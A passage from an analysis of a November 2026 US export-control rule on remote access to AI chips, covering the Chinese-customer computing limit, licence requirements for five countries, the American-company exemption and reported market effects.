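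TPP measures speed, so the limit takes no account of how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rents 750 H100s for three years stays below it, while one that rents 800 for a weekend seems to exceed it despite doing far less computing. A limit on total chip-hours would match the danger from training more closely, but suppliers would find it harder to apply before delivery because they would have to predict each customer's use.

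### Linked sites, foreign-made equipment and changes of use

The rule counts "linked data centres" together so that an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster described these as sites whose connections let them work as one system, pooling their resources, spreading jobs between them and keeping copies of the same data. The connection can be digital. The firm advised operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they supply to restricted customers separate from the rest.

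The rule also removes an exemption for small amounts of American content. Normally a foreign-made product is outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up less than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Suppose a German manufacturer builds a prefabricated data-centre module, with power and cooling, in which American-made AI chips account for a fifth of the value. The manufacturer cannot use the exemption if it knows the module will supply a Chinese customer with computing power above the limit.

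This will rarely matter for an ordinary AI server, because the chips are most of its value. Chips made in Taiwan come under US law separately, through the foreign direct product rule.

Section 744.24 also applies to chips that are already in place. If a data centre starts to supply a restricted customer above the limit, the change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, even though no chip moves. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. This includes companies that had no part in the original export, such as one that bought its servers second-hand.

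A supplier's knowledge counts only at the time of the transaction, so without this provision an operator could buy chips while it had no Chinese tenants and sign some up after delivery.

### Three examples

In each of these examples, the chips are H100s, the customer is a company in Shenzhen, and no other export rule requires a licence.

An operator with 2,000 H100s at one site in Osaka plans to rent 88 servers, or 704 chips, to the Shenzhen company. These chips have a total TPP of about 11.1 million, so the operator needs no licence. The whole site has a TPP of about 31.7 million, but the limit applies to the computing power that the customer can use. The operator could add six servers before reaching the limit. If it replaced all 704 chips with B200s, the total would rise to about 25 million and it would need a licence.

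An operator rents 400 H100s to the company in Frankfurt and wants to install another 400 for it in Munich. Each group has a TPP of about 6.3 million. If the operator runs the sites as one system, the total is 12.7 million, and a supplier that knows about the plan needs a licence to ship the servers to Munich. The operator could avoid the licence requirement by renting out 43 fewer chips or by keeping the two sites separate.

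Suppose instead that the operator installs both groups as separate systems and joins them a year later. The company now has access to more than 12 million TPP at linked sites, although the operator hasn't bought or moved anything. The operator would probably need a licence before joining the groups, because doing so changes the end use of the chips.

**A new customer in Mumbai.** An operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Indian banks. In January 2027 one of the banks leaves, and the Shenzhen company offers to rent 1,000 of the chips, which have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. The supplier did nothing wrong in 2025, because it had no reason to expect a Chinese tenant, but the operator has to get a licence before the new rental starts.

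A takeover could have the same effect with less warning. If a Chinese group bought a Mumbai software company that was already renting the 1,000 chips, the operator would be supplying a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the tenant and its programs stayed the same. The operator would have a good argument that the chips were being used as before, but it would be wise to require customers by contract to report changes of ownership.

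### Commercial recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception should help ByteDance, which uses such a system for TikTok, and Alibaba, which runs large online shops. It would not cover ByteDance's reported plan to use the Malaysian cluster for AI research.

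An exception based on use is hard to police because the same chips can do either job. A tenant can recommend videos on 2,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on them at night. An operator can see how heavily the chips are being used but usually not what for. The line between the two uses is also becoming less clear, as companies build large language models into their recommendation systems. A company could train one model that suggests products and also answers general questions.

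If a tenant switches from recommendations to training a chatbot, the operator probably needs a licence, since the end use has changed. It is less clear whether chips used for recommendations count towards the limit. If ByteDance rents 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot at the same site, the 500 have a TPP of about 7.9 million, which is within the limit, but all 2,500 together would exceed it. Excluding the 2,000 would fit the purpose of the exception.

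The reason for the exception is sound for weapons design but less sound for disinformation, which the rule lists as a danger. A social media company's recommender determines which posts millions of people see. But refusing chips to ByteDance would not give the United States control over what TikTok recommends, and the company could run a somewhat worse system on weaker hardware.

### Licence reviews and the 90-day deadline

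Officials will review applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. In January 2026, BIS said that it would keep presuming denial for H200-class chips going to Chinese companies' own sites abroad, so renting still has an advantage over buying for a Chinese company. If ByteDance rents from an independent operator, for example, the operator's supplier gets a case-by-case review.

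The difference gives Chinese companies a reason to find a nominally independent operator, so reviewers will have to check who finances the site and who controls the machines.

An applicant will probably have to identify its tenants and explain how it screens them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires for H200s going to China.

Operators that were already supplying restricted customers above the limit before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that date "face future export restrictions". The 90 days cover only existing supply, so a supplier needs a licence at once to ship more servers for the same customer. An operator whose Chinese tenants were using 10 million TPP on 18 November would also need a licence at once to raise that to 13 million, because it had not been above the limit before.

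The deadline is tight because operators must obtain the licence by then, not just apply for it. The EAR generally give the government up to 90 days, excluding pauses, to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting in late February.

A customer, however, can do a lot of computing in 90 days. If ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s had been fully running when the rule took effect, it could have completed two runs of 10²⁶ operations before the deadline and been halfway through a third.

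The threatened penalty will weigh less on an operator whose building is already full, at least until it needs spare parts or replacements.

### Controlling the chips and not the cloud service

Under section 744.24, whether chips may be supplied to the data centre, or the data centre may change how it uses them, depends on who will rent them. The section does not redefine the rental of computing power as an export.

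The approach relies on BIS's existing powers over goods. It also covers foreign operators such as Aolani and Indosat, which a ban on services provided by American companies and citizens would have missed.

The difference between controlling the chips and controlling the service is clear when a supplier is about to ship servers. It is much less clear in the Mumbai example, where an operator only signs a rental contract. BIS would say it is regulating the new use of the chips, but a critic could reply that this use consists entirely of a service BIS has told companies it does not regulate. BIS has some precedent, since it said in May 2025 that a cloud provider might make an in-country transfer by starting to train models for weapons or military intelligence. But that statement applied to a narrow set of uses, and § 744.24 applies the idea to almost any large Chinese tenant.

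The new rule narrows the old advisory opinions but leaves a good deal of cloud business outside the controls:

- Rentals of up to 12 million TPP, unless another restriction applies, such as the one on weapons work.
- Rentals of any size to customers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.
- Rentals of chips that are not advanced computing items.
- Remote use of ordinary software that the customer does not download.

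The 2009 answer about results probably also still applies, so the customer, not the provider, exports the data that a program produces. BIS's assurance that the provider need not ask about customers' nationality clearly no longer holds, because an operator now has to ask every large customer where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

Data centres inside the United States are another exception in practice. A delivery from a warehouse in California to a site in Texas is not an export, so § 744.24 does not apply to it, even if a company in Beijing will rent the machines. A Chinese company's right to rent 10,000 H100s therefore still depends on whether they are in Texas or Germany. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, written after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, was premature in stating that geography no longer limited the controls, because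 the Act has not become law.

One security argument for treating the two places differently is that American courts and agencies have direct power over an operator in Texas. But the rule's stated concern is what a Chinese company could do with a model after training it, and the company could copy the weights to China from either place.

### Uncertain terms

Operators most need to know whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 100 H100s to each of 20 unrelated Chinese startups. Each startup has access to about 1.6 million TPP, and together they have nearly 32 million. The operator needs no licence if the limit applies to each company, but is far above the limit if it applies to all restricted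 customers together.

Counting each corporate group separately would better fit the concern about training, since 20 competing startups are unlikely to pool their chips for one model. Counting them together would make it harder for one company to pose as 20 customers. Until BIS says which method applies, a cautious operator should use the combined total. Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the aggregation method as important subjects for public comments.

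Shared systems raise a similar problem. In many clouds, software sends each job to whichever machine is free, so a customer may never use more than 200 H100s at once but be able to reach any of 5,000. The customer is above the limit if "access" means the chips it could reach, but well below it if "access" means the most it can use at one time. An operator can reduce the doubt by setting a firm cap on the number of chips each customer can use.

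The treatment of finished models is also unclear. If Moonshot rented chips in Europe to run its own model for paying users, the operator would clearly be supplying computing power to Moonshot. It is less clear whether a Chinese bank is being supplied with computing power when it sends questions through an API to an American company's model running on chips in Ireland. The bank uses those chips indirectly, because they calculate its answers, but it cannot choose what program they run or use them to train its own model.

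The better reading is that the bank is buying answers rather than access to computing power. BIS expressly allowed operators to offer API access under the AI Diffusion Rule, and its 2014 opinion treated online software similarly. However, the new rule is meant to restrict both training and running advanced models, and a very large API customer could use the full capacity of more than 758 H100s. Services that let customers retrain a provider's model on their own data are even closer to supplying computing power.

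The section should not apply when a European company downloads a published Chinese model and runs it for European customers, because the computing power does not go to a Chinese company. If the Chinese developer receives a share of the revenue, one could argue that the European company is running the chips "for" the developer, but this argument seems weak if the European company chooses the model and controls the service.

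The description of linked data centres refers to sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If the "and" means that all three are required, two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's files would not count as linked. Most large cloud providers do all three between at least some of their sites, sometimes across several countries, so they may have to add up their Chinese customers over a whole region.

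It is less clear how the limit applies when the customer links the sites. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and connect them with its own software. Each operator would be below the limit and might know nothing about the others. Training one model across ten distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, which limits how much this would weaken the rule, but running finished models this way is easy because each site can answer users separately.

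### The dispute over earlier deployments

The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster called these assertions "significant but contestable". A finding that the original supply was unlawful could expose suppliers to penalties for past sales. It could also affect operators, lenders and repair companies, which are normally barred from dealing in items they know were involved in a violation.

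The best textual argument that some of these deployments already needed a licence depends on the word "for". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier text, the October 2023 headquarters test covered chips going to most other countries "for an entity" headquartered in D:5 or Macau. If an operator ordered servers only because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them, the servers were arguably for that company. INF Tech's arrangement with Indosat comes close to this.

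There are strong arguments the other way. The example in the same provision is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad, which would receive the chips itself. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a remote tenant does not receive the chips. As late as May 2026, BIS described the licence requirement as applying to exports "to entities" headquartered in these places.

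BIS had also been telling companies since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export. In its 2023 rule, BIS asked for comments on whether to control rented chips, which suggests that the rule did not already control them. The November rule also describes § 744.24 as "new". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US export controls did not previously stop data centres from offering remote access to places where sending the chips would have needed a licence.

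An advisory opinion applies to the facts that one company described, so operators could not treat the 2009 letter as a guarantee. But a company facing a penalty could fairly argue that BIS had given it no notice of a different view. For an ordinary rental by an independent operator, with no weapons work, false statements or hidden Chinese owner, the argument that the original supply was lawful is much stronger than the argument that it was unlawful.

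The 90-day deadline raises a separate legal difficulty. A licence under the EAR authorises an export, a reexport or a transfer. If an operator in Japan was already renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company on 18 November and continues to do so, it is hard to identify a new transaction for a licence to authorise, because neither the end user nor the end use has changed since the rule took effect. This may be why BIS used the rule to threaten such operators with "future export restrictions" instead of calling continued service a violation. BIS could refuse licences for their next chips or put them on the Entity List without proving that the original rental broke the law.

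## November 2026: licences for five countries and an exemption for American companies

Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has also required suppliers to get a licence before sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. In March, Aolani Cloud's suppliers could usually ship Nvidia servers to Malaysia without applying to BIS. By December they needed a licence, even for a server that only Malaysians would use.

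### The restored country list and the five additions

BIS put this destination control in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, the control restored the earlier licence requirement for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five countries.

The restoration changed little in practice, because BIS had been enforcing only the 2023 country list since it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

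None of the five added countries was on the 2023 list. Singapore is in A:6, a group of partner countries normally outside the chip licence requirement, but the requirement now applies to it because BIS named it directly. The requirement also covers transfers inside the five countries, so a Malaysian company now needs a licence to sell its used H100 servers to another Malaysian company.

商傳媒's *美國防堵AI遠端存取漏洞 新加坡與大馬等五國晶片出口管制升級* (2026) reports that officials will review licence applications case by case, and 박 (2026) points out in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that the requirement is not a ban. In 2023, BIS gave most buyers in Vietnam and Saudi Arabia a presumption of approval. If it has restored that policy along with the country list, a Malaysian operator now has a weaker claim to a licence than a Vietnamese one, although Vietnam, unlike Malaysia, is on a list of national security concerns.

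A licence requirement makes some violations easier to prove. Before November, a supplier that sent H100s to an obscure company in Johor generally broke the law only if the company was really Chinese or the chips were going on to China. To prove this, investigators had to trace the company's owners or follow the chips. Now the shipment is itself a violation if the buyer is not American and the supplier has no licence. Suppliers that comply also have to tell officials who the customer is before the chips leave.

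### The evidence for each country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and, elsewhere in the same document, calls the risk "unacceptable". The first phrase compares the five with other countries, while the second is a judgement about how much risk the United States should accept. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) observes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for either claim. It also asks how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing its existing rules better.

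The public evidence is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia. Much of it concerns Megaspeed, although BIS did not name the company as a reason for the rule. 商傳媒 reports an allegation that Megaspeed arranged to move nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. About 240,000 chips, worth $7.5 billion, allegedly went through Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary to serve Chinese customers.

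These figures are much higher than the $2 billion and $4.6 billion in earlier reports, and "serving Chinese customers" could include renting out chips in Malaysia as well as sending them to China. Still, according to 商傳媒, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, gave Nvidia's board ten days to find out whether the company had tolerated illegal sales.

The evidence also includes a case that does not involve Megaspeed. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The transactions were worth about $390 million.

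Singapore's role in the chip trade is smaller than Nvidia's billing suggests, however. Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore in the year to January 2025 but shipped less than 2% there, because many companies handle their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. The new licence requirement depends on where the chips go, so a Singaporean distributor that has servers delivered straight from Taiwan to Germany does not need a licence under it.

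The evidence of smuggling through Thailand is thinner. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, alleging that about 400 A100s had reached China. The case is evidence of diversion, but on a small scale compared with the Megaspeed allegations. Kratsios's claim about Moonshot's chips in Thailand concerned remote use, which was generally lawful at the time.

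The known Indonesian cases also involve renting. INF Tech used Blackwell chips in Jakarta, and Moonshot had a deal for more in Indonesia, but neither case shows that anyone moved chips out of the country without permission.

Brazil is the hardest choice to explain. ByteDance's TikTok plans a very large data centre in the state of Ceará, which may have drawn Washington's attention. If so, a licence requirement for the whole country was unnecessary, because the headquarters test already applied to servers that TikTok bought and the new customer test applies to large amounts of computing power that it rents.

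The list therefore seems to reflect concern about smuggling in some places and Chinese demand for rented chips in others, but it does not follow either consistently. Japan is not on it, although Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s there. BIS could have published totals, such as the number of suspicious shipments, without naming anyone. It may hold classified intelligence on all five countries, and it would have good reason not to publish the details of open investigations.

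### Adding countries and penalising governments

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments have no stated role in the decision.

This power is useful because smugglers can change their routes. If they move from Malaysia to the Philippines, Commerce can respond without designing a new control. But the power also creates a risk that is hard to estimate for a company planning a data centre in Manila, because BIS has not said how much diversion would put a country on the list. Its summary of the rule also does not explain how a country could be removed.

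BIS also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists several possible consequences:

- Restrictions on imports from the country.
- New licence requirements for advanced chips.
- A lower status for the country in the US export control system.
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

The import restrictions would cover much more than chips. They could hurt Malaysia and Thailand badly, because both sell large quantities of electronics to the United States. A lower export-control status would matter most to Singapore, which could lose its place in A:6 and the easier terms for other goods that come with it.

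"Tolerate" is a vague word on which to base such heavy penalties. A government that knows about a smuggling ring and protects it clearly tolerates evasion. It is less clear whether the word covers a government that has no law against letting Chinese companies rent chips, or one that has such a law but too few inspectors to enforce it. Other governments would be more likely to act if BIS told them what it expects, such as checks on exports of used servers or access to company ownership records.

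### Who qualifies as an American company

The five-country licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The 2023 test used similar wording, but a company's headquarters could only count against it, whereas this exemption gives qualifying companies access that their competitors lack.

According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption applies if the American company is either the end user or the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the item. Microsoft could therefore put its own servers in a building it leases from a Malaysian landlord.

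The result is probably different if a Malaysian operator buys the servers and rents all of them to Microsoft. The operator receives the chips and runs the data centre. Microsoft only uses the chips remotely, so it is probably not an end user as the EAR define the term. If so, the operator's supplier needs a licence even though an American company will use every chip. Large cloud companies rent capacity from smaller operators, so BIS should clarify how the rule treats these arrangements.

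The old uncertainty about ultimate parents also remains. An exporter in doubt should assume that a restriction covers its customer but that the new exemption does not. A data-centre company owned half by an American firm and half by a Malaysian one may not have an American ultimate parent, so its suppliers would be wise to apply for licences.

The exemption seems to require only that a company have either its headquarters or its ultimate parent in the United States. A Chinese group's subsidiary with its head office in California would qualify through its headquarters, but it would still need a licence because the headquarters test applies separately. That test does not require a licence for a Japanese group's Californian subsidiary, so the Japanese group could perhaps avoid the five-country licence by having that subsidiary own the group's servers in Thailand, depending on how substantial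 a head office BIS requires in California.

### The monthly reports

The exemption depends on monthly reports. Stan says the American companies file them, while the law firm Morrison Foerster says that duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. Morrison Foerster is more likely to be right, since the supplier would otherwise need a licence.

BIS's summary refers only to "certain reporting requirements". To check that suppliers are using the exemption properly, officials would need at least the recipient's name and ultimate parent, the address of the data centre, and the number and model of the chips. BIS could then compare the total number of chips reported at a site with the site's electricity supply, or send someone to count the servers.

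The names of the data centre's customers would be even more useful. In the 2024 programme for validated end users, BIS required operators to report on their customers twice a year. A chip supplier would struggle to do this because it may not know who rents the machines a month after delivery.

A monthly report is also a weaker safeguard than a licence because it does not let officials refuse a shipment in advance. If a report shows that 5,000 chips went to a doubtful company, the chips may already have been moved elsewhere.

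### The security case for the exemption

American ownership gives the US government more power over an operator. The parent company's executives and bank accounts are usually in the United States, where prosecutors can demand records and a court can enforce its orders. A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison. The same penalty applies to the director of a Malaysian company, but American prosecutors would first have to get the director to the United States.

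Large American cloud companies also have a lot to lose. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell to the US government and depend on regular deliveries of new chips, so diverting a few thousand processors would not be worth the risk. A supplier can also identify these companies in minutes because their ownership is public.

The exemption also saves BIS staff time that could go to reviewing unfamiliar buyers. American companies are among the biggest buyers of AI chips in South-East Asia, and BIS would otherwise have to process licence applications for all their shipments.

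These arguments work well for a company such as Microsoft but less well for American-headquartered businesses in general. In the Florida case, prosecutors alleged that the smugglers used a Tampa property company as a front. A similar company could claim the exemption to receive servers in Malaysia. Suppliers would have to notice that a small property business was ordering AI hardware, and checks of this kind already fail to catch front companies in Singapore.

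American ownership also does little to prevent some of the dangers that BIS described in January 2025. A host government can seize an American company's data centre as easily as a local one, and a local employee can steal from either. The universal authorisation issued that month included security standards and a 7% limit for each second-tier country. BIS's summary of the new exemption lists reporting as the only condition, so an American company could put half its chips in Malaysia.

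### The cost to local and allied operators

The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants to rent 2,000 H100s. Oracle can order servers for its Malaysian site and install them when they arrive. A Malaysian operator has to apply for a licence, disclose its plans to a foreign government and wait, possibly for three months or more. It can't promise the bank a delivery date and may have to tell its lenders that the chips might never come. Even if BIS approves every application, many customers will choose Oracle.

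A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers and better security than its American competitor is in the same position, and so is a company from an allied country. A Japanese, Korean or German operator gets no credit for its home country's export controls when it builds in Thailand. Thailand and Brazil are themselves "major non-NATO allies", a status the United States gives to close defence partners outside NATO.

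The distinction would be easier to defend if BIS offered other companies a way to earn the same treatment. It could exempt companies from A:5 countries on the same reporting terms, or approve individual operators after inspecting them, as it did for named operators in the Emirates. Either approach would add some risk, because BIS would have less power over a German parent than over an American one. But German authorities can investigate and punish a company that breaks German export law, so the difference is smaller than it would be for a company newly registered in Singapore.

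The exemption is in tension with the administration's wish to spread American technology. In its press release on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The exemption supports that goal if adoption means renting from American clouds, but works against it if adoption also means Malaysian and Brazilian companies buying their own Nvidia servers. Those companies now have a reason to consider Huawei, although it has few chips to spare.

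The exemption could also be defended as ordinary industrial policy. If a host country must depend on some company for AI, Washington would prefer an American one. That is a coherent aim, but it is separate from preventing diversion, and BIS gave only diversion as its reason for choosing the five countries.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The remote access rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes this as completing what BIS had announced in May 2025. BIS removed:

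- The worldwide licence requirement, so the EAR no longer require a licence for an ordinary sale of H100s to a company in Berlin.
- Most of the tier provisions and a number of licence exceptions.
- The classification 4E091, which had covered the weights of the most powerful closed models.

Most of the repeal had no immediate effect because BIS had never enforced the requirements. It does protect exporters against a later administration that might have revived them for future sales. It also lets an American developer send its best model's weights to a Saudi company without the special licence that 4E091 required. The general restrictions on listed parties and weapons work still apply.

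Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the tiers. A Malaysian university could have received about 1,700 H100s a year through the exception for small orders. That exception appears to have been removed along with the others, so the university now needs a licence even for a single server.

BIS kept two parts of the old rule, including the licence exception for manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. The exception matters more now because Malaysia and Thailand are important centres for assembling and testing electronics. A factory in Penang should still be able to receive chips under the exception and build them into servers, but it needs a licence to deliver those servers to a Malaysian data centre.

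The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. The new customer test depends on it. If a Japanese operator buys B200s made in Taiwan, installs them in Osaka and rents them to Tencent, BIS can require a licence only because the direct product rule covers those chips. If BIS had returned to the narrower 2023 version, applying the customer test to foreign-made chips in Japan or Germany would have been much harder.

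### Chip designers and foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made another change that depends on headquarters, in this case those of chip designers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) established a presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, and the new change limits how foundries and packaging companies can overcome that presumption.

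*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes three ways of doing so. The designer could be one that BIS had approved or authorised. Otherwise, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished product had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

The second and third ways are now closed if the designer is located or has its ultimate parent in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five new countries. BIS's summary refers to designers in destinations that "face a license requirement", which suggests that Israeli companies are unaffected, since Israel is in D:4 but is exempt from the requirement as a member of A:6.

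According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from disguising orders for AI processors. A company sets up a firm in South-East Asia, divides a processor into pieces with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and orders them from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan, so that each order looks like one for an ordinary chip. 商傳媒 reports that foundries and packagers also can no longer rely on a designer's claim that its product is for consumer electronics.

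The change also affects honest designers. A small Singaporean company that designs phone chips could previously use one of 24 approved packaging companies, six of them Korean, without getting BIS's approval itself. It now has to become an approved or authorised designer. Having an American parent may not help, because the restriction also depends on where the designer itself is located.

### The rules in force by location, operator and customer

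The table shows whether a supplier needs a licence to deliver H100s to a data centre in December 2026, with the reason in brackets. "Restricted" means a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The last column applies when restricted customers will have access to more than 12 million TPP. The table covers only cases where no licence exception applies and no party is on a restricted list.

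| Location of data centre | Operator | No large restricted customer | Large restricted customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Any | No licence | No licence |
| Germany, Japan and most other countries | Not restricted | No licence | Licence (customer) |
| Germany, Japan and most other countries | Restricted | Licence (operator) | Licence (operator and customer) |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | American | No licence, with monthly reports | Licence (customer) |
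| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Other unrestricted | Licence (location) | Licence (location and customer) |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Restricted | Licence (location and operator) | Licence (all three) |
| United Arab Emirates | Approved by BIS | No licence | Licence (customer) |
| United Arab Emirates | Not approved | Licence (location) | Licence (location and customer) |
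| Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and others in D:1 or D:4, unless also in A:5 or A:6 | Any | Licence (location) | Licence (location and customer) |
| China, other D:5 countries and Macau | Any | Licence (location) | Licence (location and customer) |

The chance of approval depends on why a licence is needed and which chips are being shipped. Applications required by the customer test are reviewed case by case. For China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security has also reviewed applications for H200-class chips that meet its conditions case by case since January 2026, but Blackwell chips still face a presumption of denial. A shipment that needs a licence for more than one reason must pass the review for each one.

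If an American operator wants 10,000 H100s for a site in Malaysia, its supplier needs no licence as long as the reports are filed. The operator can rent 700 of the chips to a company in Shenzhen. If it plans to rent out 1,000, which exceeds the limit of 12 million TPP, the supplier needs a licence for the customer even though the operator is American. If the operator later sells some servers to a Malaysian company, that sale also needs a licence.

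A Malaysian operator next door needs a licence for even one server, whoever its customers are. If it has a large Chinese tenant, reviewers must also consider that tenant. The location requirement applies to new exports and transfers, so the operator does not need a licence to keep serving its existing customers with chips it lawfully bought in 2025.

A Japanese operator in Thailand is treated like the Malaysian one. Its Japanese parent would help only if it built in Japan, where it needs no licence unless it has a large restricted customer. It could then serve Thai customers over the network. Tokyo is about 4,600 kilometres from Bangkok, so a round trip through optical fibre would take at least 46 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but a Thai hospital that has to keep its patients' data in the country could not use a data centre in Japan for that data.

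The last case is a Chinese-owned operator in Germany. The destination control does not cover Germany, but Greenberg Traurig explain that an exporter cannot rely on the recipient's physical location. The operator's ultimate parent is in China, so its supplier needs a licence for new chips even if all the operator's customers are German.

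## After November 2026: responses, effects and enforcement

BIS announced the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and within ten days some sellers of Nvidia chips had adopted a stricter one. They told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report that relied on two unnamed people. The customer test in the BIS rule still lets a Chinese company use up to 757 H100s remotely without a licence. Nvidia's own earlier limit was also looser than the sellers' rule, and barred sales only to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

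A blanket refusal only requires the seller to check whether there are any Chinese tenants, which is easier than applying the legal test, where it must add up chips across linked sites and interpret terms that BIS has not defined. If many sellers do the same, a startup in Shanghai that wants to rent 50 chips will lose access that BIS chose to leave open.

### Rents, resales and deliveries

Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI computing power, publishes an index of rental prices. On this index, the hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's fastest chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier.

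The index cannot show how much of the fall the rule caused, because the period began more than two weeks before the announcement and the scandal over Megaspeed's links with Nvidia broke on 8 November.

Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said that Asian operators that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies now had spare capacity and were offering it to customers in the United States and Western Europe. He did not name the operators. A signal takes at least 136 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to Singapore and back through optical fibre, but this delay hardly matters for a training job that runs for weeks. Renting to an American customer also solves the operator's problem with the customer test, but not with the location requirement in the five countries.

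Other companies are trying to sell the hardware itself. Stan reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Chips already in Malaysia are harder to sell than those still in Taiwan, because a sale to another Malaysian company now needs a licence from BIS.

A B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. At the price per chip of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, eight B200s would cost about $560,000, so the Shenzhen price was probably several times the ordinary one, even though B300s are newer and more expensive. If the server has the usual eight chips, that money would rent an equivalent server abroad for nearly seven years. A smuggler could therefore earn a large profit by moving an unwanted server from Johor to China. Without an earlier Shenzhen price for comparison,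 these figures are not evidence that the rule widened the gap.

Taiwan's China Times, which Stan cites, reported that new orders for B300s were also taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, and those for GB300s 14 to 26 weeks. These long waits suggest that buyers elsewhere could absorb much of the surplus.

The evidence on deliveries comes mainly from news reports. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the new list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. The reported halt did not extend to Brazil, although the same licence requirement applies there. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article.

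AIAIAI.FYI also cites the article's estimate that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule. At November's rental price, that would rent about 40,000 B300s for five years. The total combines delays and cancellations, so some of this business may return if BIS grants licences.

Lenders had become cautious before the rule existed. Banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls had therefore already caused some of the damage that people may later attribute to the rule.

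Forecasts for the region are much less certain. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, half of it for Chinese customers. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and some of those projects might never have gone ahead anyway. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers would have the most trouble raising money.

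### What Chinese developers expect

Moonshot reportedly forecast that losing overseas computing would stretch the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. Nobody could have tested this by early December, because operators already supplying large Chinese customers can continue until 17 February 2027, and a model released this winter will mostly reflect computing done before the rule. If Moonshot is right, the first clear sign would be no major model appearing in the middle of 2027, but outsiders would still have to separate the effect of the rule from ordinary delays.

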